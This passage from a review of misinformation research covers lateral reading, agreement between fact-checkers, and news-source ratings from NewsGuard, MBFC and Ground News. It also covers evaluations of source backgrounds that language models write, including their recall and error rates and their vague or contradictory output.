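The historians were experts in source criticism, but they and the students tended to stay on the page and read it closely. They were often impressed by the page's logo, layout or list of references, all of which the publisher controls. The fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once and reached better conclusions in less time. The study was small. It also tested lateral reading under favourable conditions, because the researchers chose sites whose background was important and easy to find.

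Later trials suggest that people can learn the method. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in government classes in an urban US school district. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging the credibility of online content than the 228 in ordinary classes. The team matched classrooms instead of assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

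*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) tested a much shorter intervention in two online experiments with 5,387 participants in total. Some participants saw a pop-up that advised them to look at other websites and to consider more than the top search results. The pop-up had a narrower effect, improving accuracy only when participants didn't know the source of the information. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally, and the pop-up and payment together worked better than either alone. Some people evidently know how to check a source but need a reason to make the effort.

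### When searching makes false claims more believable

Searching online can also make people more likely to believe misinformation. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues report five experiments in which US participants judged recent news articles. The researchers asked some of them to search online for evidence about an article's central claim first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common answer as correct.

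In the first experiment, people asked to search were about 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an absolute increase of about six percentage points. In the second, participants judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Among those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had been wrong corrected themselves. The effect also appeared with articles several months old, which fact-checkers had had time to address.

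To find out why, the researchers recorded some participants' searches with a browser extension. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. One cause of these poor results was the choice of search words. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site among the top results, compared with 21% of other searches. A made-up story often has distinctive wording, and pages that repeat it tend to be the ones spreading the story. Researchers use the term *data void* for a subject on which a search finds little except such pages.

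A person in a data void may never see conflicting evidence. Several pages may seem to confirm the article when they all repeat one report, as in the Pogba story.

Aslett and colleagues asked people to look for evidence about the claim, while lateral reading starts with a search for the publisher, so these results don't show that lateral reading fails. Searching for a false story's headline can return ten copies of the story, but searching for the outlet's name may return a description of its record. The experiments do show that "search for it online" is poor advice without guidance on what to search for and which results to trust.

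Searching also increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources, but it didn't consistently increase belief in true articles from mainstream sources. The effect on discernment is therefore less clear, because searching may just have made people trust low-quality sources more.

In an earlier experiment, *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments and reduces partisan bias*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023) found that searching for evidence helped. They asked online workers to judge 374 articles, and the workers' judgements agreed best with journalists' when they had to search for evidence and link to the best item they found. The team pooled many workers' answers, so one person's poor search results had little effect. It also measured performance over a whole set of articles, while Aslett and colleagues' main result concerns false ones.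 Both findings could therefore be correct, but someone who checks a claim alone is in a situation more like that of Aslett and colleagues' participants.

### How often professionals agree

Professional fact-checkers search better than most people, but they don't always reach the same verdict. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Both had checked only about one statement in ten, and their ratings of those statements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, on a scale that works like Krippendorff's alpha. They mostly agreed on plain truths and outright falsehoods, and disagreed more about statements in between.

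Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found far more agreement in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*. They matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked and found only one real conflict after allowing for small differences in the ratings. Both organisations use scales with several steps, so one may call a claim "false" and the other "mostly false". Such differences lower Lim's kappa, but Lee and colleagues set them aside. Fact-checkers seem to agree closely on whether a claim is broadly true or false, but less closely on the degree.

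Fact-checking organisations also choose what to check, and they may see each other's work before they publish. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. It tests how well AI systems answer questions about politics and current events, and it needed reliable human verdicts for comparison. Specialists with fact-checking experience independently judged claims from the systems' answers, using outside sources. They could mark a claim only as true or false, and were told to reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicted, so ambiguous claims counted as true.

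The specialists' alpha was just 0.39 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.51) on a test set of about 300 claims, and 0.47 on an earlier set of about 200. They agreed more often than 0.39 might suggest, because alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when about 80% of the claims are supported, as in the test set. If the specialists marked a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 means that two of them disagreed on about 20% of claims, close to the estimate for CONFACT's annotators.

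The specialists' written reasons also showed that they mostly agreed about the facts but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council gives it a serious legitimacy problem. Two people can find the same statements by the same governments and still disagree about whether these amount to "most states", and a description of the publishers would not help them resolve that.

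The strictness of the standard also affected the final labels. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an automated judge had marked false and the specialists had marked true. In 60% of them, the automated judge was right or had flagged a real ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. A test that treats the specialists' verdicts as the truth would count some of these automated verdicts as mistakes.

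The specialists agreed much more about sources than about claims. Their alpha was 0.83 when they sorted cited sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. When they judged whether a state controlled an outlet's editorial decisions, their alpha was 0.69 in the test set and 0.93 in the earlier set. Both judgments are simpler than deciding whether an outlet is reliable, since the "journalistic" type includes both careful and careless newspapers.

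Good sources did not guarantee correct answers either. When Wilde and colleagues tested four AI systems from spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for source quality, 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its answers contained no false claim. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.5, scored 74.3 for its sources, and 91.1% of its answers had no false claim. Part of this gap may come from the method. The automated judge that checked the claims used GPT-5.5 and an earlier OpenAI model, and it tended to reject claims that the specialists accepted. Claude's answers also contained more claims on average, about 17 against 14, which gave them more chances to include a false one. Even so, an answer can misreport a reputable source, and a reader will catch that error only by comparing the answer with the source.

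## Using a source rating or background written by people

Researching an outlet takes time, and a poor search can lead to more pages that repeat the same false story. Readers can instead consult the ratings or descriptions that several organisations publish for thousands of news sites. Some experiments show that such ratings make people less willing to share false headlines. There is much less evidence that they help people choose between two articles that contradict each other.

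### How three organisations assess outlets

MBFC's volunteers write a report on each outlet and rate its political bias, factual reporting and credibility separately. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 of these reports, which contained an average of about nine links each. Readers can also use a report to find connections between outlets. According to MBFC's report on Natural News, a US site that promotes conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the site's founder, Mike Adams, also owns other sites, including News Target. A reader who found the same story on both could work out that the sites are probably not independent.

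NewsGuard is a US company that employs trained journalists and editors to rate news sites. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) lists its nine criteria. Five are about whether a site avoids repeatedly publishing false content, presents information responsibly, corrects errors, separates news from opinion and avoids deceptive headlines. The other four are about whether it is open about its ownership and funding, its advertising, who is in charge and who wrote the articles. Sites that score at least 60 points out of 100 get a green shield, and lower-scoring sites get a red one.

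Two equally accurate sites can get different NewsGuard scores because one names its writers and the other doesn't. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of a site's claims are true, and the score can't be used directly as a source's accuracy in the two-source calculation. However, a large difference in scores probably shows which site is more accurate.

Ground News is a news aggregator that groups articles about the same event and labels each outlet's political leaning. It averages ratings from several other organisations, including MBFC, so agreement between Ground News and MBFC is not independent confirmation.

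All three cover popular outlets better than obscure ones. NewsGuard (2022) reported that it had rated more than 8,400 sites, which accounted for 95% of people's engagement with news in seven countries. But somebody who checks an unusual claim may land on a site that few people read. Schlichtkrull found MBFC reports for 29 of 40 sources, two that disagreed on each of 20 questions. Nine of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information, so only half of the sources had an adequate report.

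A checker usually wants information about both sources. If the gaps in MBFC's coverage of Schlichtkrull's sample were random, MBFC would have some report on both sources in about 52% of disagreements and an adequate report on both in about 24%. MBFC has added several thousand outlets since then, so its coverage may now be better.

### Disputes over bias

Ratings of news outlets are politically controversial, especially in the United States. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, wrote to large technology companies to question their use of NewsGuard. Conservative critics say NewsGuard treats right-wing outlets unfairly.

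NewsGuard has given both good and bad ratings to outlets on each side of politics. When Aslett and colleagues ran their study in 2020, CNN and Fox News both had green shields, while the left-wing Daily Kos and the right-wing Gateway Pundit had red ones. But in *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) compared the scores and political leanings of 262 outlets and found that those at the extremes tended to score lower, particularly on the right. This could be because NewsGuard's staff are harsher on these outlets or because the outlets make more mistakes.

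Braghieri and colleagues note that NewsGuard's scores correlate strongly with several other measures of reliability, but the people behind those measures may share NewsGuard's assumptions. Ratings by ordinary people are a better check on NewsGuard's scores. *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts* (Celadin, Capraro and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which laypeople's ratings of news sources correlated very highly with those of professional fact-checkers. So the ratings probably don't just reflect the politics of a small profession, although laypeople also tend to distrust any outlet they haven't heard of.

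ScienceUpFirst's *Best practices for source based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness* summarises research that found NewsGuard's assessments fairly rigorous. It recommends checking whether a rating has changed over time, and warns against assuming that everything on an "untrustworthy" site is inaccurate. Schlichtkrull warns that MBFC's reports may be biased or incomplete. Readers can at least check the evidence if a report includes links, which they can't do if they see only a coloured shield.

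### Reliability, leaning and description

Experiments on "source information" have tested several different things under that name:

| Kind of information | Example | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability rating | NewsGuard's score, MBFC's factual rating | How careful the outlet generally is |
| Leaning label | Ground News's "left", "center" or "right" | Which claims the outlet may want to be true |
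| Descriptive background | MBFC's text about owners, funding and failed fact-checks | Why the outlet might be wrong on this subject, and which other outlets it is connected to |

A label showing a source's political leaning is a poor substitute for a reliability rating. Two outlets with the same politics can differ greatly in how carefully they check facts, and a partisan outlet can be right about a claim that suits its side.

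People also know much more about the political leaning of news sources than about their reliability. Braghieri and colleagues asked over 3,000 US Facebook users about the news pages they followed. Users' estimates of their pages' average leaning correlated fairly well with the measured leaning (*r* = 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), but their estimates of average reliability correlated only weakly with NewsGuard's scores (*r* = 0.19). Among users whose pages had a low average reliability score, 31% believed it was high.

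The researchers explained NewsGuard's measure of reliability to the users and excluded anyone who twice failed a question about it, so it is less likely that the users had a different idea of reliability in mind. The researchers also found the same pattern when they used MBFC's factual ratings instead. A reliability rating is therefore more likely than a leaning label to give readers new information.

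### Showing only the publisher's name

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* is a review that combines many earlier experiments. Participants in those experiments usually rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, typically laid out like Facebook posts. They usually didn't see a second outlet deny the story. The experiments below used similar designs or tracked people's reading habits, and none centred on pairs of contradictory articles.

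The simplest source information is the publisher's name. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed 562 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey text, and some saw both the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. Participants rated each headline's accuracy and said whether they would share it. The gap in belief between true and false headlines did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the gap in sharing. Adding the banner also made no difference in a second experiment with 1,845 people.

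Dias and colleagues suspected that people could guess from a headline what kind of site had published it. They collected 600 headlines from 60 outlets, split equally among mainstream, highly partisan and fake-news sites. One group of people rated the headlines without knowing the publisher, and another group rated how much they trusted the publishers. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. For most headlines, the publisher's name only confirmed what readers already thought.

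Naming the publisher should therefore matter when a headline's plausibility doesn't match people's trust in its publisher, and a final experiment with 2,007 people confirmed this. Learning the publisher lowered belief in plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised belief in implausible headlines from trusted ones.

Using a source rating doesn't necessarily improve people's judgement. In one study, researchers fact-checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that participants had found plausible. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained some falsehood, but couldn't settle the other 21. A reader who rejected all 120 because of their publishers would reject almost twice as many true headlines as ones found to contain some falsehood.

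Dias and colleagues conclude that emphasising publishers would make people worse at telling truth from falsehood for these headlines. Whether it would do so across all 600 is unknown, because the team did not fact-check the other 480. If publishers' names lowered belief in all 120 by the same amount, overall discernment would fall only if the 600 included more than about one false headline for every two true ones. This is because the fewer false headlines there are, the more each one counts in the average belief in false headlines.

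These figures also don't apply directly to cases where sources disagree, because Dias and colleagues did not select headlines that anyone had denied. A plausible headline from a fake-news site is more likely to be false if a reliable outlet denies it.

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that access to source information did improve people's ability to tell whether news was true. Its series of experiments measured people's judgements of news in real time, while most earlier studies used older articles. Source information may have helped because readers of fresh news know less about the story and rely more on who published it.

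A trusted name can also make a false story more convincing. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users messages containing true or false news, some naming BBC News as the source and others naming no source. The BBC's name made messages more credible, even though some of them were false. The experiment measured belief and had no conflicting sources, but its result matters for source ratings. A reader who looks up the BBC's rating without checking that the BBC published the story will be more confident in a fake story.

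### NewsGuard labels in everyday browsing

A publisher's name is useful only to readers who know something about the publisher, and a rating can give other readers the information they lack. Aslett and colleagues tested this in 2020 while people browsed as usual. They encouraged a randomly chosen group of their US participants to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put coloured shields beside links in search results and on social media for three to four weeks. Of all the participants, 3,337 completed both surveys, and 968 also shared their browsing data.

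The extension's labels did not lead participants to visit noticeably fewer unreliable sites or more reliable ones than the control group, or to trust the media more. All participants also judged ten widely shared statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The extension had no detectable effect on belief in the true or the false statements, with estimated effects smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

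The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the share of the encouraged group that installed the extension, 95% and 57%. The effect is tiny with either figure. If the share was 57%, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations across the whole group would mean an effect of about 0.05 among those who installed it.

Many participants may have had little need for the labels. More than 65% of those who shared their browsing data had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average NewsGuard score of the news they read was 87.6. They also had few chances to compare labels in search results, since the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

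The labels may have helped the tenth of participants who had previously read the least reliable news. The average score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were active and by 8.6% in the two weeks afterwards. NewsGuard highlights these gains in its own account of the study and attributes the second to a further two weeks of access, but the free version had stopped showing ratings by then. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people had learned which sites to avoid. The gain could also be a chance finding, because this group included only about 97 of the 968 participants and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

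The belief questions measured whether weeks of seeing labels made people generally better informed. They didn't test fact-checking, because participants judged the statements in a survey, not beside a labelled article. Someone who looks at a label while deciding whom to believe might benefit more from it.

An experiment by Braghieri and colleagues supports the idea that timing matters. Over five weeks, they gave some Facebook users personalised information about the reliability of news outlets. Others got a screen where they could follow or unfollow news pages with one click, and a third group got both. Of the users who got only the screen, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. The information alone had no detectable effect on which pages people followed, but together with the screen it raised the average reliability of those pages, and the changes lasted at least four weeks. The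 study measured reading habits, not the accuracy of beliefs. Still, a checker with two contradictory articles open must make a decision, much like the users who got both the information and the screen.

### Star ratings and willingness to share

Celadin and colleagues tested a rating that was harder to overlook. They showed 1,627 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines and asked how likely they would be to share each one. A control group saw no ratings. The other participants saw the publisher rated from one to five stars on half the headlines. Some of them learned that the ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers, and the rest learned that they came from 970 laypeople.

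The following table shows the differences from the control group on a scale from 0 (extremely unlikely to share) to 100 (extremely likely). None of the changes for true headlines was statistically significant.

| Who rated the publishers | Headlines | False headlines | True headlines | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | With stars | −8.4 | +0.6 | +9.0 |
| Laypeople | With stars | −4.2 | +1.1 | +5.2 |
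| Fact-checkers | Without stars | −6.4 | −1.9 | +4.5 |
| Laypeople | Without stars | −3.5 | −0.2 | +3.3 |

The ratings made people less willing to share false headlines without making them noticeably less willing to share true ones. But much of the improvement also appeared on headlines without stars, where participants had learned nothing about the publisher. The improvement on those headlines was half as large as on headlines with stars when fact-checkers gave the ratings, and almost two thirds as large when laypeople did. Celadin and colleagues think the stars reminded people to consider accuracy in general. The improvement was larger on headlines with stars, by 4.5 points for fact-checkers' ratings and 1.9 for laypeople's, and only this difference clearly comes from the information in the ratings.

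The choice of headlines also favoured the ratings. The false headlines came from seven sites known for fabricating or distorting news, and the true ones came from sites that fact-checkers rated as highly reliable. Anyone who followed the fact-checkers' star ratings would almost always have been right. Dias and colleagues' headlines were harder to judge because many true ones came from badly rated sites, where a star rating could have misled people.

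Celadin and colleagues measured sharing, not belief, and people may decline to share a story even if they believe it. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, measured both in a simulated social network with 415 participants. Every account, including each participant's own, had a badge with a credibility score. Participants' scores changed depending on how they responded to true and false posts. The badges increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones, and participants liked and shared fewer false posts. This is good evidence that ratings can improve discernment, but the scores were for user accounts, not news outlets. Participants also had a reason to be careful because their responses affected their own scores.

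### Ground News labels and ChatGPT's verdicts

Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, compared a curated label with an assessment by a language model. They recruited 1,000 people, who each rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

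| Condition | What participants saw with each headline |
|---|---|
| Control | No cue about credibility |
| Ground News | A label for political leaning |
| Reversed Ground News | The opposite leaning label |
| ChatGPT | A verdict on the headline: accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate |

The headlines also came with varying numbers of likes, shares and comments, which had no significant effect on either rating.

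All the cues raised the average accuracy rating above the control group's. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised it most, with ChatGPT's verdicts close behind. ChatGPT's verdicts raised willingness to share the most. Hoq and colleagues hypothesized that AI assessments influence perceived accuracy more than institutional ones do. They describe this hypothesis as "strongly" supported in one place and "partially" supported in another, and "partially" fits the accuracy ratings better.

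These average differences were small. The published test statistic for a comparison of three conditions implies that condition accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in accuracy ratings. The test also appears to treat about 15,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

When the political leaning labels were correct, participants rated headlines that matched their own politics as more accurate. When the researchers reversed the labels, this advantage shrank or turned into a disadvantage. The headlines were the same, so participants seem to have responded partly to the political side on the label. A leaning label can apparently change whether people believe a headline without giving them any evidence about whether it is true.

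Participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts gave the highest ratings to headlines it called accurate and the lowest to those it called inaccurate. By the same kind of calculation, the verdicts accounted for about a third of the variation in this group's ratings. But ChatGPT probably called the less plausible headlines inaccurate, and people would have doubted many of those anyway. To separate the effect of the verdicts from that of plausibility, researchers would have to compare this group's ratings of each headline with the control group's. Hoq and colleagues mention further models in which ratings rose after a positive verdict and fell after a negative one, but they don't show the results.

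ChatGPT's verdicts had less effect on highly educated people and frequent social media users. In these groups, the Ground News labels lowered perceived accuracy whether the labels were correct or reversed. Ground News was less persuasive to conservatives than to liberals and moderates, while ChatGPT's effect varied less with people's politics. Hoq and colleagues suggest that people see ChatGPT as more neutral.

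The study doesn't show whether either cue helped people judge the headlines correctly. It measured how accurate people thought the headlines were, but the paper doesn't report which headlines were true or how often ChatGPT's verdicts were correct. If many of the headlines were false, a cue that raised the average rating made people's judgments worse.

The study does not show that people trust AI more than human raters, because the two cues contained different information. The ChatGPT cue was a verdict on the headline itself, while the Ground News label described a political leaning. People would presumably also rate a headline low if a human fact-checker had called it inaccurate. For a fair comparison, researchers could show everyone the same verdict and tell some participants that a person wrote it and others that ChatGPT did.

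### When a curated rating should help

A rating can improve a verdict only if it gives readers information they didn't have. Many people can guess from a sensational headline that the site behind it is unreliable, and most have a fair idea of an outlet's politics. They know less about its reliability, so a reliability rating should help most with an unfamiliar site that looks professional and makes a plausible claim. It can also mislead people most there, because many plausible stories on badly rated sites are true. The rating is more useful when another outlet denies the story, but readers still need to compare the evidence in the two articles.

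To be useful, a rating must also differ between the two sources. NewsGuard had given green shields to 99% of the sites on one list of mainstream outlets, so when two of these outlets disagree, a reader will nearly always see two green shields. Their detailed scores may still differ, but a small difference is weak evidence. If one outlet is right about 90% of disputed claims and the other about 80%, the better outlet has only a 69% chance of being right when they disagree, according to the two-source calculation. A curated background should help much more when a mainstream newspaper contradicts a site that regularly invents stories.

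A source's rating also has to apply to the subject of the claim. A newspaper with an excellent general record may be less reliable about its advertisers, and a single score doesn't show such differences. A written background can describe them if its writer knew about them, but it only helps readers who take the time to read it.

These conditions are inferences from experiments that mostly used single headlines. The CONFACT test's curated condition used conflicting evidence but was far too small to confirm these inferences.

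## Using a source background written by a language model

A language model can write a background for almost any outlet, including outlets that MBFC hasn't covered. But when researchers compared such backgrounds with MBFC's reports, the backgrounds left out most of the reports' facts and contradicted some of the others. Nobody appears to have shown that these backgrounds improve people's verdicts on claims.

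### From first draft to finished text

Schlichtkrull's method, which later researchers have adapted, starts with what the model learned in training. The researcher gives the model an outlet's name, asks for a brief list of information about the outlet's funding, bias and failed fact-checks, and tells the model to leave out anything it doesn't know.

The system then runs six Google searches, each combining the outlet's name with one topic: ownership, funding, "about", political leaning, fact-checks or retracted articles. Schlichtkrull also tried letting the model write its own queries, but the fixed ones worked better. The system collects the top 30 results for each query. It excludes MBFC and any site that links to it, because the model could otherwise copy the text that Schlichtkrull compares its output with.

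Each query has a matching question, such as "Who owns The Guardian?" A smaller model called DeBERTa searches the results for an answer and extracts a short passage. The language model then receives its first draft along with some of these passages and adds whatever seems relevant. The system repeats this step until it has used all the passages, because together they could exceed the model's input limit. The instructions in every round forbid the model to delete anything.

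The model writes the background from these extracts alone, so it can't easily rank them by importance. In its background for The Guardian, GPT-3.5 included the owner's apology for the founders' role in transatlantic slavery and, as a separate point, the £10 million programme that followed. Neither fact helps a reader decide whether to believe the accompanying Guardian article about chemical weapons in Syria.

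Nichols and colleagues kept most of this method but replaced the live searches with MEDIAREF, a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so other researchers can repeat the test without paying for searches or getting different results each time. Ge and colleagues instead changed the first draft, which their model writes from ten of the outlet's article titles and a summary of its Wikipedia page. The model then revises the draft after 42 searches.

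### Fact recall and error rate

Schlichtkrull scores a generated background by comparing it with MBFC's report on the same outlet. GPT-3.5 fills in 42 sentence templates, such as "_ owns Natural News", with details from MBFC's report. It then judges whether the background and the report each support the resulting statement, contradict it or do neither. Schlichtkrull discards statements that MBFC's report neither supports nor contradicts.

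*Fact recall* is the share of the remaining statements on which the two texts agree. The *error rate* is the share that one text supports and the other contradicts. Suppose MBFC's report yields 20 statements, and the generated background agrees with six, contradicts two and doesn't address the other 12. Its recall is 30% and its error rate is 10%, but it contradicts MBFC on 25% of the eight statements it addresses.

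In Schlichtkrull's tests, GPT-3.5 with search had a recall of 26.1% and an error rate of 6.3%. Without search, its recall was 22.7% and its error rate 6.2%.

The low recall is partly due to the scoring. When Schlichtkrull scored MBFC's reports against themselves, recall was only 84.1% and the error rate was 3.4%, whereas a perfect scorer would have given 100% and 0%. The generated texts are also much shorter than MBFC's, because the instructions ask for brevity. GPT-3.5's averaged 176 tokens (words or parts of words), while MBFC's averaged 477.

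Schlichtkrull examined ten generated texts and found that the most common omission was a name, such as the editor's, which hardly matters to a fact-checker. Names were missing in seven cases. But the texts also left out three failed fact-checks and three descriptions of editorial stance, which could change a reader's mind about an outlet.

The scoring also misses some problems. In ten MBFC reports that Schlichtkrull checked by hand, the templates captured only 59.8% of the facts on average. Most of the facts they missed connected one outlet to another. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly named Mike Adams as the owner of Natural News but didn't mention his other websites, such as News Target. The error rate doesn't count invented statements on subjects that MBFC's report doesn't cover.

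The scoring treats MBFC as the truth, so a contradiction doesn't always mean that the model is wrong. For example, MBFC's report attributes Natural News's funding to online advertising, while GPT-3.5 attributed it mainly to sales of health supplements and other products. The site could earn money from both.

### Results with newer models

In July 2026, Nichols and colleagues published results for eight models, each tested with and without the documents in MEDIAREF. The last column below shows how often a text contradicts MBFC when it addresses one of MBFC's facts (the error rate divided by the sum of recall and error rate).

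| Model | Recall without documents | Recall with documents | Error rate with documents | Contradictions among facts addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9% | 28.2% | 8.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.3% | 29.9% | 9.0% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.8% | 27.8% | 5.5% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.5% | 24.6% | 7.6% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 24.9% | 26.2% | 9.8% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 29.0% | 9.8% | 25% |
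| Mistral 7B | 28.1% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 27.0% | 7.2% | 21% |

The models' recall was about 24% to 30%, and their error rates were about 5% to 11%. GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors, but it contradicted MBFC on about one in six of the facts it addressed. Scoring MBFC's reports against themselves gives about 4% by the same calculation, so faulty scoring probably explains only a small part of GPT-5 mini's rate.

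Access to the documents raised recall by at most three percentage points. This is surprising because Nichols and colleagues had added the pages that MBFC's writers cited, so the collection should have contained much of the relevant information. The system must have lost a lot of it when it ranked the documents, extracted the passages or updated the draft.

GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, was the newest model tested. Nobody appears to have published recall and error rates for the strongest models of 2026. Those models may do considerably better, particularly if they can choose their own searches and read whole pages. The test limited every model to the same six queries and short extracts, so its results are weak evidence of how good a background from a current chatbot with web search would be.

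### Does an easier decision mean a better one?

In Schlichtkrull's test of people, 11 researchers in automated fact-checking, hate speech analysis and related fields each answered ten questions using extracts from two web pages that disagreed. Five questions were about controversial subjects, such as whether Syria had complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and five were about claims that fact-checkers had refuted. For each question, Schlichtkrull randomly decided whether to show source backgrounds that GPT-3.5 had written with the help of search.

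After each answer, participants rated the difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) and reported whether they had had enough information:

| | With backgrounds | Without backgrounds | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of deciding which source to trust | 1.95 | 2.88 | 0.004 |
| Difficulty of answering the question | 2.24 | 2.81 | 0.133 |
| Reported having enough information | 78.2% | 70.9% | 0.746 |

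Only the first difference was statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, is about 0.4 to 1.5 points. The difference would remain significant after correcting for the three outcomes tested, so the backgrounds probably made choosing a source feel easier for these participants.

Schlichtkrull didn't report whether participants chose the right source or answered correctly. The five questions about refuted claims had known answers, so they could have been scored. But 11 people answering five questions each would have produced only about 27 answers per condition, with a margin of error of about 26 percentage points on the difference between conditions. All of those claims were also false, so suspicion alone would have raised the scores, as it could have in the CONFACT test.

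A misleading background can also make a decision feel easier. In the earlier two-source example, a background that greatly overrated outlet B left the reader 68% confident in B, even though B is usually wrong when the two outlets disagree. That reader would still find the choice easier than someone with no background, who stayed at 50%.

Participants may also have found the task easier with a source background partly because it saved them time. The questionnaire asked them not to search the web, but some did so anyway when they had no background, and searching is more work than reading a prepared text. If a search would have turned up better information, though, using the text instead saves effort but reduces accuracy.

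In the second half of the experiment, participants compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single source, with and without a generated background. They preferred the answer written with a background in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other answer in 26, and rated the two equally good in 29. They also rated answers with backgrounds less misleading, at an average of 1.57 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for answers without.

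They were much more evenly split on which answer gave a better understanding of the subject, choosing the one with a background 69 times and the other 56 times, with 95 ties. Schlichtkrull reports this result as significant, but a fair coin would split 125 tosses at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time. Schlichtkrull told GPT-4 in both conditions to explain why the reader should or shouldn't trust the source. The background gave it material for that explanation, which may be why people preferred the responses written with one, even if the answer itself was no more accurate.

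### Empty reassurance about local newspapers

A background can mislead a reader even if every statement in it is true. Nichols and colleagues rated 108 generated texts from 0 to 3 on informativeness (how much the text helps a reader judge the outlet's credibility) and on verifiability (how easily a reader could check its statements). A text that contained only general facts with unclear implications scored 1 for informativeness.

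Of the 34 texts about local news outlets, 71% scored at most 1 for informativeness and 80% at most 1 for verifiability. Mistral, for example, wrote that The Jackson Sun tries to be balanced "like many local newspapers" but may have leanings that aren't always apparent. That sentence would fit almost any newspaper, but a reader who sees it beside an article may think somebody has checked the outlet.

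Mistral added that there was "no public record" of The Jackson Sun failing fact-checks by reputable organisations. That may be true, but it means little if fact-checkers seldom look at local newspapers. Suppose that an outlet is equally likely to be careful or careless, and consider two cases with invented numbers:

| | Careless outlet has a failed fact-check on record | Careful outlet has one on record | Probability that an outlet with a clean record is careful |
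|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers often examine it | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| Fact-checkers rarely examine it | 4% | 0.5% | 51% |

A clean record raises the probability from 50% to 82% for the outlet that fact-checkers often examine but makes almost no difference for the other, even though the background would describe both records in the same words. The reader needs to know how closely anyone has examined each outlet, and the generated texts rarely include this.

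The model may also have missed a failed fact-check, as GPT-3.5 did in Schlichtkrull's sample. Even a correct background can make two very different outlets look alike in their record of failed fact-checks. GPT-3.5 named no specific failed fact-check for either The Guardian or SANA, the Syrian state news agency, though it described SANA as a mouthpiece for the government. A reader who compared the two outlets only on failed fact-checks would not learn which to trust on Syria.

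Ge and colleagues give a similar example for Oxford University Press, where the generated background includes the claim that the publisher has "no record of any failed fact-checks". Fact-checkers mostly examine news and political statements, so the lack of failed checks is weak evidence of an academic publisher's reliability. The rest of the background, which describes peer review and editorial standards, is more useful.

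### Errors that updates leave behind

The instruction not to delete anything is meant to keep facts from the first draft, but it also keeps mistakes. Nichols and colleagues found explicit contradictions in three of the 108 texts, and updates had caused two of them. In its background for the Boston television station WBTS, Llama first wrote that it had found no notable failed fact-checks. An update added that a series on media bias had cited the station for distorting facts, but did not describe the incident. Someone who reads only the first statement will get a better impression of the station than someone who reads both.

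In seven of its 27 texts, Mistral instead left out material from the beginning when it made an update. For the Tulsa station KJRH, it replaced nine points about location, affiliation, ownership and funding with the words "Same as previous response". The reader never sees the previous response, so the text no longer shows who owns the station.

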